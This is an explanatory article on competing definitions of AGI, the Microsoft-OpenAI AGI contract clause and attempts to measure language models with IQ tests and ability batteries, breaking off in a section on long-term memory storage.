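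Shane Legg defines an AGI, without reference to economic value, as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. He has since called a machine at this level "minimal AGI", to distinguish it from one that could match the greatest human minds. The definition requires only typical human performance, but a machine that cannot do even one of these tasks does not qualify. Murray Shanahan, another AI researcher, emphasises learning. He defines an AGI as an AI that is not specialised for particular tasks and can learn to perform as broad a range of them as a human.

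AGI arrived years ago by the loosest of these standards. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that models such as GPT-4 already qualified, because generality is the property that matters. The models could discuss a wide range of topics, perform many kinds of task, handle images as well as text, work in several languages and pick up a new task from an instruction or a few examples. Morris and colleagues reply that a definition must measure performance as well as generality, and that a model that writes code but often gets it wrong is not yet general enough. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig must also assume some minimum level of performance, since they would not count a program that accepted questions in many languages but could answer none of them.

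### Ten tasks and a bet

Two people who disagreed about AI's prospects managed to agree on a list of tasks. On 30 December 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, bet on whether AI systems would be able to do at least eight of these ten by the end of 2027:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters.
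2. Read a new mainstream novel and answer similar questions reliably, including ones that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, up to the standard of the New York Times, without obvious fabrications.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
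6. Reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert.
7. Write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write screenplays that could win an Oscar, on the same condition.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same condition.
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer can check.

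Gary Marcus is a scientist known for his scepticism about generative AI, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI succeeds, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it does not. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result would not depend on advances in hardware. Ten completely separate systems would not count, though the bet allows some tailoring to each task. The judges, whom both men must accept, will consider whether each task is feasible with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. After a mathematician questioned the last task, the two men limited it to proofs that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics and set the pass mark at 20 papers out of 20.

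Marcus and Brundage count four of the ten tasks as ones ordinary adults could do, two as requiring experts, and four as pushing the most proficient humans to their limits. A machine must do eight to pass, so it needs at least two from the hardest group even if it can do all the others. One commenter on the post thought that the prize-winning books, screenplays and discoveries verged on superintelligence. The eight-of-ten rule is lenient in another respect, because a machine could pass without being able to follow a film or learn a new video game. Marcus and Brundage claim only that success would be strong evidence of generality, which is more defensible than treating the list as a definition.

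### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

Legg also co-wrote the Google DeepMind paper, with Morris and six others, which proposes a scale instead of a single threshold. They begin with six principles that they think any definition of AGI should satisfy. A definition should concern what a system can do rather than how it does it, so it should not require consciousness or human-like understanding. It should cover both generality and performance. It should include cognitive tasks and "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but physical ability is optional.

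Their fourth principle is that a system has to demonstrate an ability but doesn't have to be in use. Otherwise a change in the law could decide whether a machine was an AGI. The fifth is that the test tasks should resemble things people value in real life, even if they are harder to score than ordinary benchmarks. The last is that a definition should mark stages along the way, as the standard levels of driving automation do for cars.

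The scale divides systems by breadth into narrow and general. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. Both categories have the same levels of performance, and the examples show where the paper placed systems in 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
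| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing online piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
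| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the chess program Stockfish | None |

A general system at level 5 would be a superintelligence. The placements are approximate. For instance, AlphaGo is at level 4 here, but *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* rates it superhuman.

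A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. Morris and colleagues judged that in September 2023 the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, which made them "Emerging AGI". No public system had reached "Competent AGI", the level that Morris and colleagues think best matches many earlier ideas of AGI, including Legg's and Shanahan's. They place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at the Emerging level and OpenAI's at Exceptional.

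The scale is not yet a test, because Morris and colleagues do not say which tasks belong on the list and hesitate to say what share of them a system must pass. They think the share will probably be very high but below 100 per cent, because people's abilities are uneven too and people still count as generally intelligent. They propose that testers keep adding tasks, since nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do. They also leave open whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory.

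Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, from a human doing everything to an AI acting entirely on its own. More capable systems make higher autonomy possible, but people may reasonably choose less. A system that waited for human approval at every step could therefore count as AGI under their definition, but it might not under OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous".

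### The clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For several years a great deal of money depended on what "AGI" meant. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, 2026). The contract became public as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (Techyes, 2026).

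Those words are hard to apply in a commercial dispute, and a later agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a number. The Information reported on the agreement in December 2024, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors. OpenAI would have AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the comparison with human workers, so a system would have had to meet both conditions. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit before 2029.

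A profit figure is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but profit depends on much besides intelligence. Cheaper chips or a weaker competitor could raise a system's profits above the threshold without any change in what the system can do. The phrase "ability to generate" is also open to dispute, because somebody would have to estimate profits that the system had not yet made.

The companies changed the procedure on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first. A declaration would no longer end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products, which would last through 2032.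 TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* noted that nobody had said who would sit on the panel, who would choose them or how they would decide. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* reports that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August.

Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement on Microsoft's site, dated 27 February 2026, that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. They amended the agreement on 27 April. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total, and that Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI.

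Willison and The Verge both concluded that the clause was dead. The companies did not say so in the announcement, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close in September. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report that Brockman told journalists the term AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. He described it instead as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

### One machine under each definition

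Imagine a system called Ledger. It beats 99 per cent of adults at mathematics and does office tasks as well as the median office worker, but every Monday it loses whatever it learned the week before. It keeps what it learned in training, so it can still do algebra and write a business letter, but it no longer knows the new client's name or the filing system a colleague taught it on Thursday.

| Definition | Is Ledger an AGI? | Deciding factor |
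|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | It could pass in one sitting | An interrogator who came back a week later could catch it |
| Nilsson's employment test | No, but it gets a partial score | It cannot do physical jobs, or office jobs that build on last week's work |
| OpenAI's charter and the 2019 contract | No | It matches the median office worker and does not outperform people at most work |
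| Suleyman's test | Probably not | It would forget its own business dealings every week for months |
| Legg's minimal AGI | No | People can typically remember what they learned last week |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Yes | It handles many topics and tasks and can learn within a conversation |
| Marcus and Brundage | No | It could do seven of the ten tasks at most |
| Levels of AGI | Emerging, or Competent if lasting learning is optional | The paper leaves open which tasks are compulsory |
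| Reported profit condition of 2023 | Unknown | Its abilities alone do not determine its profits |
| Expert panel of 2025 | Unknown | The companies published no criterion for the panel |

Counting seven of the bet's tasks as met is generous to Ledger. That count includes all four ordinary tasks, both expert ones and the conversion of proofs, but not the books, screenplays or discoveries.

The DeepMind scale compares Ledger's mathematics only with that of adults who have the relevant skill, so Ledger ranks lower than it would among all adults. Suppose 2 per cent of adults have advanced mathematical training and they are also the best 2 per cent. A system that beats 99 per cent of all adults is then in the middle of the trained group, which makes it Competent, two levels below Exceptional. Ledger's office work is Competent too. Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new skills essential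 to generality, so they would probably rate Ledger Emerging because of its forgetting.

If engineers gave Ledger a lasting memory and changed nothing else, it could plausibly meet Legg's definition and reach Competent AGI. It would still fail the charter and the bet, mainly because its work is not at a high enough level. A notebook in the harness might have the same effect as a lasting memory, at least for facts that are easy to write down.

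### Whether evidence can settle the argument

In the 1950s the philosopher W. B. Gallie described what he called essentially contested concepts, such as art and democracy. People who understand these words still argue endlessly about how to apply them. Calling a country a democracy both describes and praises it, so people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether it deserves the name.

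Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that AGI is at least partly a concept of this kind, and that more evidence about what machines can do cannot be expected to end the dispute by itself. For example, after a 2023 claim of "sparks" of AGI in an early version of a leading model, people largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it amounted to general intelligence. The leading definitions also measure different things. Google DeepMind's levels rate how well and how broadly a system performs, Chollet's definition measures how efficiently a system learns, and a third proposal compares a machine's profile of mental abilities with that of a well-educated adult.

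To show how much the choice of definition matters, Aguilera Briones judged the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks under several families of definition. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on a scheme of capabilities, profiles of mental ability, or efficient learning. The paper acknowledges that this is an illustration rather than an experiment, since one person chose the definitions and did all the scoring. It also argues that people should ask who wrote a definition and who benefits from it. The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI shows why, since OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration of AGI and Microsoft stood to lose.

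Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions. One condition is that the rival parties recognise a common example of the thing they are arguing about. Human beings seem to be that example, since most of the definitions above measure machines against them. But the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural."

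Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has a less gloomy explanation for the quarrel. He suggests that a vague destination naturally looks vaguer from close by. *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point using a trip to New York. People setting out from far away don't need to decide whether they mean the state or the city, because both are in the same direction, but as they get closer they have to choose a borough and then a street. On this account, the term "AGI" was good enough when every version of it was far off, and the arguments became heated because machines now satisfy some versions and not others.

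This explains the timing of the dispute well. In 2005 nobody needed to know whether an AGI must remember what happened the week before, because no machine came close under any definition. The post also treats the disagreement as a sign that AGI is near, which is a weaker inference. Companies with money at stake would argue about the definition however far away AGI was, and machines could be close to meeting Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition while remaining far from meeting OpenAI's. The comparison with New York works only if the definitions of AGI are close together, as places within the city are, and nobody has shown that they are.

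Irving's point and the contested-concept argument can both be true, but they lead to different predictions about what would happen if everyone stated a precise definition. If vagueness is the whole problem, people should stop arguing once they agree that Ledger meets one definition and fails another. If "AGI" is also a term of praise, they will keep arguing about which definition deserves the name. Continued argument seems more likely while the term still attracts investors and headlines.

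Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, would rather drop the term "AGI". She thinks it stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in a way earlier systems were not but fell short of human level in most respects. People now imagine such different things when they hear the term that it no longer has even a rough shared meaning. The public terms between Microsoft and OpenAI already set dates that don't depend on it, with revenue payments now running through 2030 and the licence through 2032, whatever OpenAI builds.

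## IQ tests given to machines

Psychologists use IQ tests to compare one person's mental abilities with other people's, and since at least 2023 enthusiasts and researchers have been giving these tests to language models. Journalists now report IQs of 136 or 145 for some models. Those figures are easy to misread, mainly because an IQ is a relative score, unlike a height or a weight.

### How testers arrive at an IQ

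IQ stands for "intelligence quotient", and it was originally a quotient. Early in the twentieth century, Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised a test that gave each child a mental age. In 1912 William Stern proposed dividing mental age by actual age, as *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) recounts. A ten-year-old who did as well as the average twelve-year-old had a quotient of 1.2, which later testers wrote as 120. The method makes little sense for adults, since a forty-year-old who reasoned as well as the average twenty-year-old would have an IQ of 50.

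Modern tests, such as the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, use rank instead. The publisher first gives the test to a norm sample, a group of people chosen to represent the population, and records how many points people of each age score. Later test-takers are compared with their own age group:

$$\text{IQ} = 100 + 15 \times \frac{x - m}{s}$$

Here $x$ is the person's raw score, $m$ is the average raw score in the age group, and $s$ is the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely its scores spread around the average. Suppose people in their late twenties average 40 points and people in their early seventies average 32, both with a standard deviation of 8. A raw score of 52 gives an IQ of about 122 in the younger group and about 137 in the older one. A machine has no age, so the tester has to choose an age group, and in this example the choice changes the machine's IQ by 15 points.

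Publishers also adjust the scores to fit a bell curve, so that each IQ corresponds to a fixed rank. About 84 per cent of people score below 115 and about 98 per cent below 130. Because IQs express rank, a score of 140 does not indicate twice the intelligence of a score of 70. It means that someone did better than about 99.6 per cent of people, compared with about 2 per cent for a score of 70. If psychologists had picked an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people, with the same performance, would score 300 and 767, and the higher score would be more than two and a half times the lower.

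### Where the scale runs out

On the bell curve, about one person in 740 has an IQ of 145 or more. The norm sample for the fourth edition of the Wechsler scale had 2,200 people, so it should have contained about three of them, and most of its age groups probably had none. About one person in 31,600 has an IQ of 160 or more. A publisher would need a sample about fourteen times as large to expect one such person, so scores beyond 160 are extrapolated from the curve, without test data to support them.

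Machines quickly reach the top of the scale on some tasks. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave parts of the Wechsler test to six models, and all six got the maximum score for repeating strings of digits. The human test stops at nine digits, so a model that could repeat hundreds would get the same score as a person who repeated nine, about three standard deviations above average.

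*What AI scores while we can still keep score* (2026) takes the scale much further by estimating IQ from how rare an achievement is. About 4.1 million Americans are born each year, and roughly one American every two years gets a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. That is about one in 8 million, which corresponds to an IQ of 177 on the bell curve. AI systems got perfect scores in July 2026, so the post gives them a "Math IQ" of at least 177. The arithmetic is right, but a perfect score is rare for many reasons besides intelligence, including that most pupils never enter the contest. The same method would give any world record holder, as one person in 8 billion, an IQ of about 195, even if the record had nothing to do with intelligence.

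### Puzzle scores on a public tracker

The most widely quoted machine IQs come from TrackingAI, a site run by Maxim Lott. In March 2024 Lott gave several models Mensa Norway's online IQ test, which has 35 visual puzzles. Each shows a grid of shapes, and the test-taker works out the rule behind it and picks the missing shape. The models had failed such tests when given the images, but GPT-4 had sometimes reasoned correctly about a picture it had misread. Lott therefore described each puzzle in words, precisely enough that a smart blind person could in theory draw it. With these descriptions, GPT-4 averaged 13 right out of 35, an IQ of 85, according to his post *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024). Claude 3, which came out that week, scored above 100.

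Mensa Norway does not report scores below 85. Lott noticed that each question was worth about three points near that level and extended the scale downwards at the same rate. With six possible answers to each puzzle, random guessing gets about 5.8 right:

$$85 - 3 \times (13 - 5.8) \approx 63.5$$

A program that picks letters at random therefore gets an "IQ" in the sixties. A person with that IQ can hold a conversation and find the way home, so a program and a person with the same score can have very different abilities.

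TrackingAI still uses the Mensa Norway puzzles. Text-only models get descriptions of the puzzles, and models that handle images get the original pictures. Bug.hr's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026) reports that if a model refuses to answer, TrackingAI may repeat the question up to ten times and scores the latest answer. The site also has an unpublished test. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* describes it as 100 pattern-recognition questions, designed to avoid anything in the models' training data.

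The April 2025 scores below come from CryptoSlate, the April 2026 scores from Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* (2026), and the July 2026 scores from ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026).

| Date | Model | Published puzzles | Unpublished puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | GPT-4o | 95 | 64 |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 136 | 116 |
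| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 145 from images, 73 from text | Not reported |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 130 from text, 82 from images | Not reported |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Not reported | 130 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported | 136 |

GPT-5.6 was the first model to score above 130 on the unpublished puzzles. If the scale is sound, a score of 136 means that the model solves more of these puzzles than about 99 per cent of people would. Small differences between models mean much less, because a model that can solve 80 per cent of such puzzles will typically vary by about 2.4 right answers from one set of 35 to another, or about seven IQ points at three points per answer. TrackingAI averages each model's seven latest runs, but that does not remove the effect of which puzzles are in the set, and CryptoSlate notes that the site published no margins of error. CryptoSlate's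 *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* gives GPT-5.4 Pro 150 on the public board rather than 145, a difference that may amount to one or two puzzles.

### Tests with the Wechsler scales

Puzzle tests cover one kind of reasoning, whereas the Wechsler scale also covers vocabulary, general knowledge, arithmetic and memory. In Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered*, a psychologist describes giving ChatGPT some of the scale's verbal parts. It defined words such as "gadget" in more detail than the manual required for full marks, and it got the maximum score on general knowledge and on explaining what two things have in common.

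*The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024) used more of the scale. It turned the verbal and memory questions into text prompts and gave the visual ones only to models that could process images. It could not calculate a full IQ for any model, because a full IQ includes processing speed.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tested six models from 2023 and 2024 in much the same way, and trained clinical psychologists scored the answers according to the test manual. The researchers left out the subtests in which people arrange blocks or mark symbols by hand. The models scored very high on the verbal and working memory subtests but mostly got the lowest possible scores on the subtests that use pictures.

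| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

All six models scored in the bottom 0.1 per cent of people at spotting what is missing from a picture. *Does ChatGPT Belong in Mensa?* (Cohen, 2024) describes a similar result from the University of Southern California, where researchers found that models had trouble with visual puzzles like Raven's matrices, a classic test of abstract reasoning.

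To track later models, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote 428 new questions in the style of the Wechsler tasks, with number strings up to 1,600 items long, and gave them to six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro. One puzzle about balancing shapes on scales came in a word version and a picture version. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 90 per cent in words and 69 per cent in pictures, which the researchers take as a sign that the models' design favours language. But Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97 per cent of both. Success at spotting the missing part of a picture also rose, from 53 per cent to 80 per cent. The researchers suggest that larger models and better tuning may not be enough to overcome the weakness with pictures, but their latest results make that look less likely.

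### Old questions and new ones

IQ tests are designed for test-takers who have not seen the questions. The Mensa Norway puzzles are online, and in April 2025 o3 scored 20 points higher on them than on the unpublished set. An obvious explanation is that the Mensa puzzles were in o3's training data, but the unpublished puzzles might also be harder, or TrackingAI might convert raw scores on them to IQs more strictly. CryptoSlate complains that the conversion is not transparent.

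The gap was 31 points for GPT-4o, 20 for o3 and 9 for Llama 4 Maverick. If one test were just harder by a fixed amount, the gap would be about the same for every model, so the variation suggests that difficulty is not the only cause. However, GPT-4o's score of 64 is close to what Lott calculated for guessing on the published test, so some of its gap may be an effect of scoring near the bottom of the scale.

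Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026) reports a gap in the opposite direction, with a model it calls GPT-5.5 Pro scoring 130 on the unpublished puzzles but only 73 on the published ones. Seeing the questions in advance would not lower a score by 57 points. A fault in how the test was presented to the model, or in how TrackingAI read its answers, seems more likely than a sharp drop in the model's reasoning.

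Keeping the questions private helps, but a model can still learn how to solve that type of puzzle. Rotations, alternating colours and shapes that add together appear in thousands of practice puzzles, and a developer may train a model on many of them. According to CryptoSlate, TrackingAI's researchers acknowledge that their precautions do not rule out indirect exposure or familiarity with the format. People also improve at these puzzles with practice, but no person practises on as many as a model can be trained on.

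### Whether the test measures the same thing

In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed that anyone who claims a computer is intelligent should have it take a proper IQ test. David Dowe and José Hernández-Orallo, who had designed the "anytime" test for people, animals and machines, replied in *IQ Tests Are Not for Machines, Yet* (2012). They pointed to a program of under a thousand lines, written by Pritika Sanghi and Dowe in 2003, that scored close to the human average on several IQ tests and could do nothing else. IQ tests are short because they leave out the many abilities that nearly every person has, such as understanding speech, recognising objects and learning from experience. A tester cannot assume that a machine has these abilities.

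Psychologists have a condition for comparing two groups on one test, called measurement invariance: the test must measure the same thing in the same way in both. Test-takers with equal ability should then have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. If $X$ is the score, $\theta$ the ability and $g$ the group, the condition is

$$P(X \mid \theta, g) = P(X \mid \theta)$$

A mathematics exam in English fails this condition if one group reads only Spanish, because a good mathematician in that group will get a poor mark.

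Repeating digits is a plausible example of the same failure in machines. A person has to hold the digits in mind after hearing them, so the task measures memory under strain, and a top score reflects an unusual ability. A language model has the whole string in its input and can copy it, so a top score reflects only an ordinary feature of its design.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues found something similar with vocabulary. They tested models on increasingly rare English words, which people find harder, but the models did about equally well on all of them. This might only mean that the questions were too easy, since even the weakest Gemini model got 96 per cent right. On the original Wechsler test, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored in the top 0.1 per cent of people for general knowledge but at the 9th percentile for vocabulary. Very few people would have that combination, because those who know many facts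 usually know many words.

Scores on the picture puzzles can also depend heavily on presentation. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 130 when it read descriptions of the puzzles and 82 when it saw the images. If both versions measured only reasoning, the scores should have been close. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that tests can make a test-taker seem more or less intelligent than it is. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to people's body language, while other test-takers do poorly because they have trouble seeing the material or do not know the procedure. The 82 may therefore underrate the model's reasoning. The 130 may overrate how well it could do on the original puzzles, since someone else had already worked out which features of the pictures to describe.

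None of this amounts to a formal test of measurement invariance, which would require scores from many comparable machines on each question. But Galatzer-Levy and colleagues warn against assuming that human brains and these models share a structure, and the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to put both on one scale.

### Ranking machines against machines

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues propose periodically re-norming their questions against reference models, which would rank each model among other models rather than among people. This is sensible for tracking progress, but it does not produce an IQ in the usual sense. Human norms work because a few thousand people can represent a population that changes slowly. Krakauer (2026) explains in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that language models have no such population. They are successive designs, each meant to improve on the last, and their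 training data overlap.

Suppose the models on sale this year average 50 on some test, with a standard deviation of 10, and next year's average 60 with the same spread. A model that scored 50 would go from a machine IQ of 100 to 85 in a year without changing. Its machine IQ would also depend on whether the norm group included every small variant that developers released or only their best models.

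### One number for uneven abilities

A person's score on a 35-puzzle test can help predict their other abilities because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists summarise as the g factor. A puzzle score is less useful for predicting the other abilities of a machine with a jagged profile, meaning very high ability in some areas and very low in others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's three Wechsler scores average about 124, which is far from each of them.

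Gabriel Alfour argues in *There is no IQ for AI* that people have a vague notion of an AI's IQ that is particularly bad for reasoning about AI progress. *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI* objects more narrowly to placing people and machines on one scale. Doing so would make sense if machines improved at the same rate on every task, but they can beat people at one task and be hopeless at a closely related one.

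A model's IQ score may also be a poor guide to how well it does useful work. Dhar and colleagues compared models' results on puzzle-style intelligence benchmarks with their results on practical tasks, such as answering questions, and with people's preferences between their answers. The models that did best on the puzzles were often not the best on the other measures.

No IQ score could serve as a threshold for AGI. The average person is the standard example of general intelligence, and IQ tests are scaled so that the average score is 100, so a threshold could not be higher than that. But Ledger, the imaginary system that forgets every Monday what it learned the week before, could score 145 in an afternoon and still be unable to keep an office job.

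### What unpublished puzzles can show

The tests are still useful for comparing models, despite the objections to human norms. If two models get the same private puzzles in the same form and one solves many more, it is better at those puzzles. This comparison doesn't require a norm sample or measurement invariance between people and machines. OpenAI's score on TrackingAI's unpublished set rose from 116 with o3 to 136 with GPT-5.6, which is good evidence of real improvement at this kind of reasoning if the questions and procedure stayed the same. Raw counts of right answers would show the improvement more clearly than IQs, though readers can use the human norms to judge how hard the puzzles are for people.

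Using data from both the published and unpublished tests, Jaš (2025) found that models released within the previous year often scored in the top tenth of the human range, while earlier models had clustered around the average. Most disputes about individual scores don't affect a change this broad.

### IQ points per year

The best-known attempt to measure the speed of such changes is AI IQ, a site created by the entrepreneur Ryan Shea. It shows a gain of roughly 60 points in 30 months, or about 24 points a year, from about 75 for GPT-4 Turbo in October 2023 to about 135 for the best models of early 2026. The models did not take an IQ test. As VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) explains, the site takes results from 12 benchmarks in abstract reasoning, mathematics, programming and academic subjects, converts each to an IQ with "hand-calibrated difficulty curves", and averages the four subject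 scores. If Shea had drawn the curves more steeply, the same models would have gained more points a year.

Scores from actual puzzles give other speeds.

| Scores compared | Change | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Published puzzles, Claude 3 to o3 | From over 100 in March 2024 to 136 in April 2025 | At most 33 |
| Published puzzles, o3 to GPT-5.4 Pro | From 136 in April 2025 to 145 in April 2026 | 9 |
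| Unpublished puzzles, o3 to GPT-5.6 | From 116 in April 2025 to 136 in July 2026 | 16 |
| AI IQ's converted benchmarks | From 75 in October 2023 to 135 in early 2026 | 24 |

The drop from 33 to 9 on the published puzzles does not show that progress slowed, because a model that already solves nearly all of 35 puzzles has few left to solve. *The Smartest AI Models in 2026* (Voronoi, 2026), which puts the 2025 leader at 135 rather than 136, also shows that the leading models' scores are close together near the top.

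A deeper problem is that equal gains in IQ need not be equal gains in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts this with temperature, where one more degree Celsius is always the same amount hotter. No existing scale of AI capability has that property, so nobody can tell from scores alone whether progress is steady or accelerating. One reason, according to *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, is that a test's designer may have packed many tasks into a narrow band of difficulty. A model that improves slightly within that band will gain many points, while one that improves a great deal beyond it may gain few. Epoch AI reports a rise of 14 points a year on its own capabilities index since September 2024. The index puts o3 at 147, but its units are unrelated to IQ.

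A 15-point gain in IQ moves a model past far more people near the middle of the scale than near the top. A model that goes from 85 to 100 overtakes about a third of all people, while one that goes from 145 to 160 overtakes about one person in 760. If the unpublished scores kept rising by 16 points a year, they would reach 160 early in 2028 and 200 in the middle of 2030. On the bell curve, an IQ of 200 corresponds to about one person in 76 billion, so probably nobody alive would match the machine.

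## Batteries of abilities and the search for a general factor

Psychologists use a battery, a collection of tests of different abilities, to get a fuller picture of a person than one set of puzzles can give. They look at the profile of scores as well as the total. AI researchers have begun to test machines this way. They have also borrowed the statistical methods that first led psychologists to speak of general intelligence, and use them to check whether models that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest.

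### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a machine whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks; the sceptic Gary Marcus; and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who works on the theory of human abilities behind the definition.

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, arranges mental abilities in three layers. General intelligence is at the top, and broad abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems, are in the middle. Each broad ability covers several narrow ones, such as working out a rule from examples. Psychologists built the theory from more than a century of data on which tests people tend to do well on together. Publishers have since revised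 almost all the major tests that clinicians give to individuals to follow a similar structure.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the theory into ten domains worth 10 per cent each, and a score of 100 per cent counts as AGI. They leave out physical skills.

| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
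| Reading and writing | Find the battery's warranty period in a product manual | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a contest problem in algebra | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a card-sorting rule from feedback alone | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Watch a film and answer questions about it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a phone number after two days' worth of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
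| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Notice that an aeroplane in a picture lacks a wing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Of those points, 12 came from handling images and sound, where GPT-4 scored zero, and 13 came from mathematics and reasoning.

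The battery is a list of tasks rather than a program that computes a score. Some tasks use existing exams. For example, a system gets both points for science if it earns top marks in two of the three sciences on the Advanced Placement exams that American pupils take. For other tasks, a tester tries examples and judges the answers. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that testers may arrive at different totals, but see an advantage in letting them use the best tests available at the time. In October 2025 they thought it unlikely that any system would score 100 per cent within a year. Their website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026.

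### Why both models score zero for storing memories

Long-term memory storage is the ability to learn something new and retain it for days. A tester might give the system a limerick, a short story, or several faces with names. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, the tester opens a new session, with tools such as internet search switched off, and asks the system to recall the material. A few tests last a week, including one in which a user asks for the Oxford comma and the system has to keep using it without a reminder.

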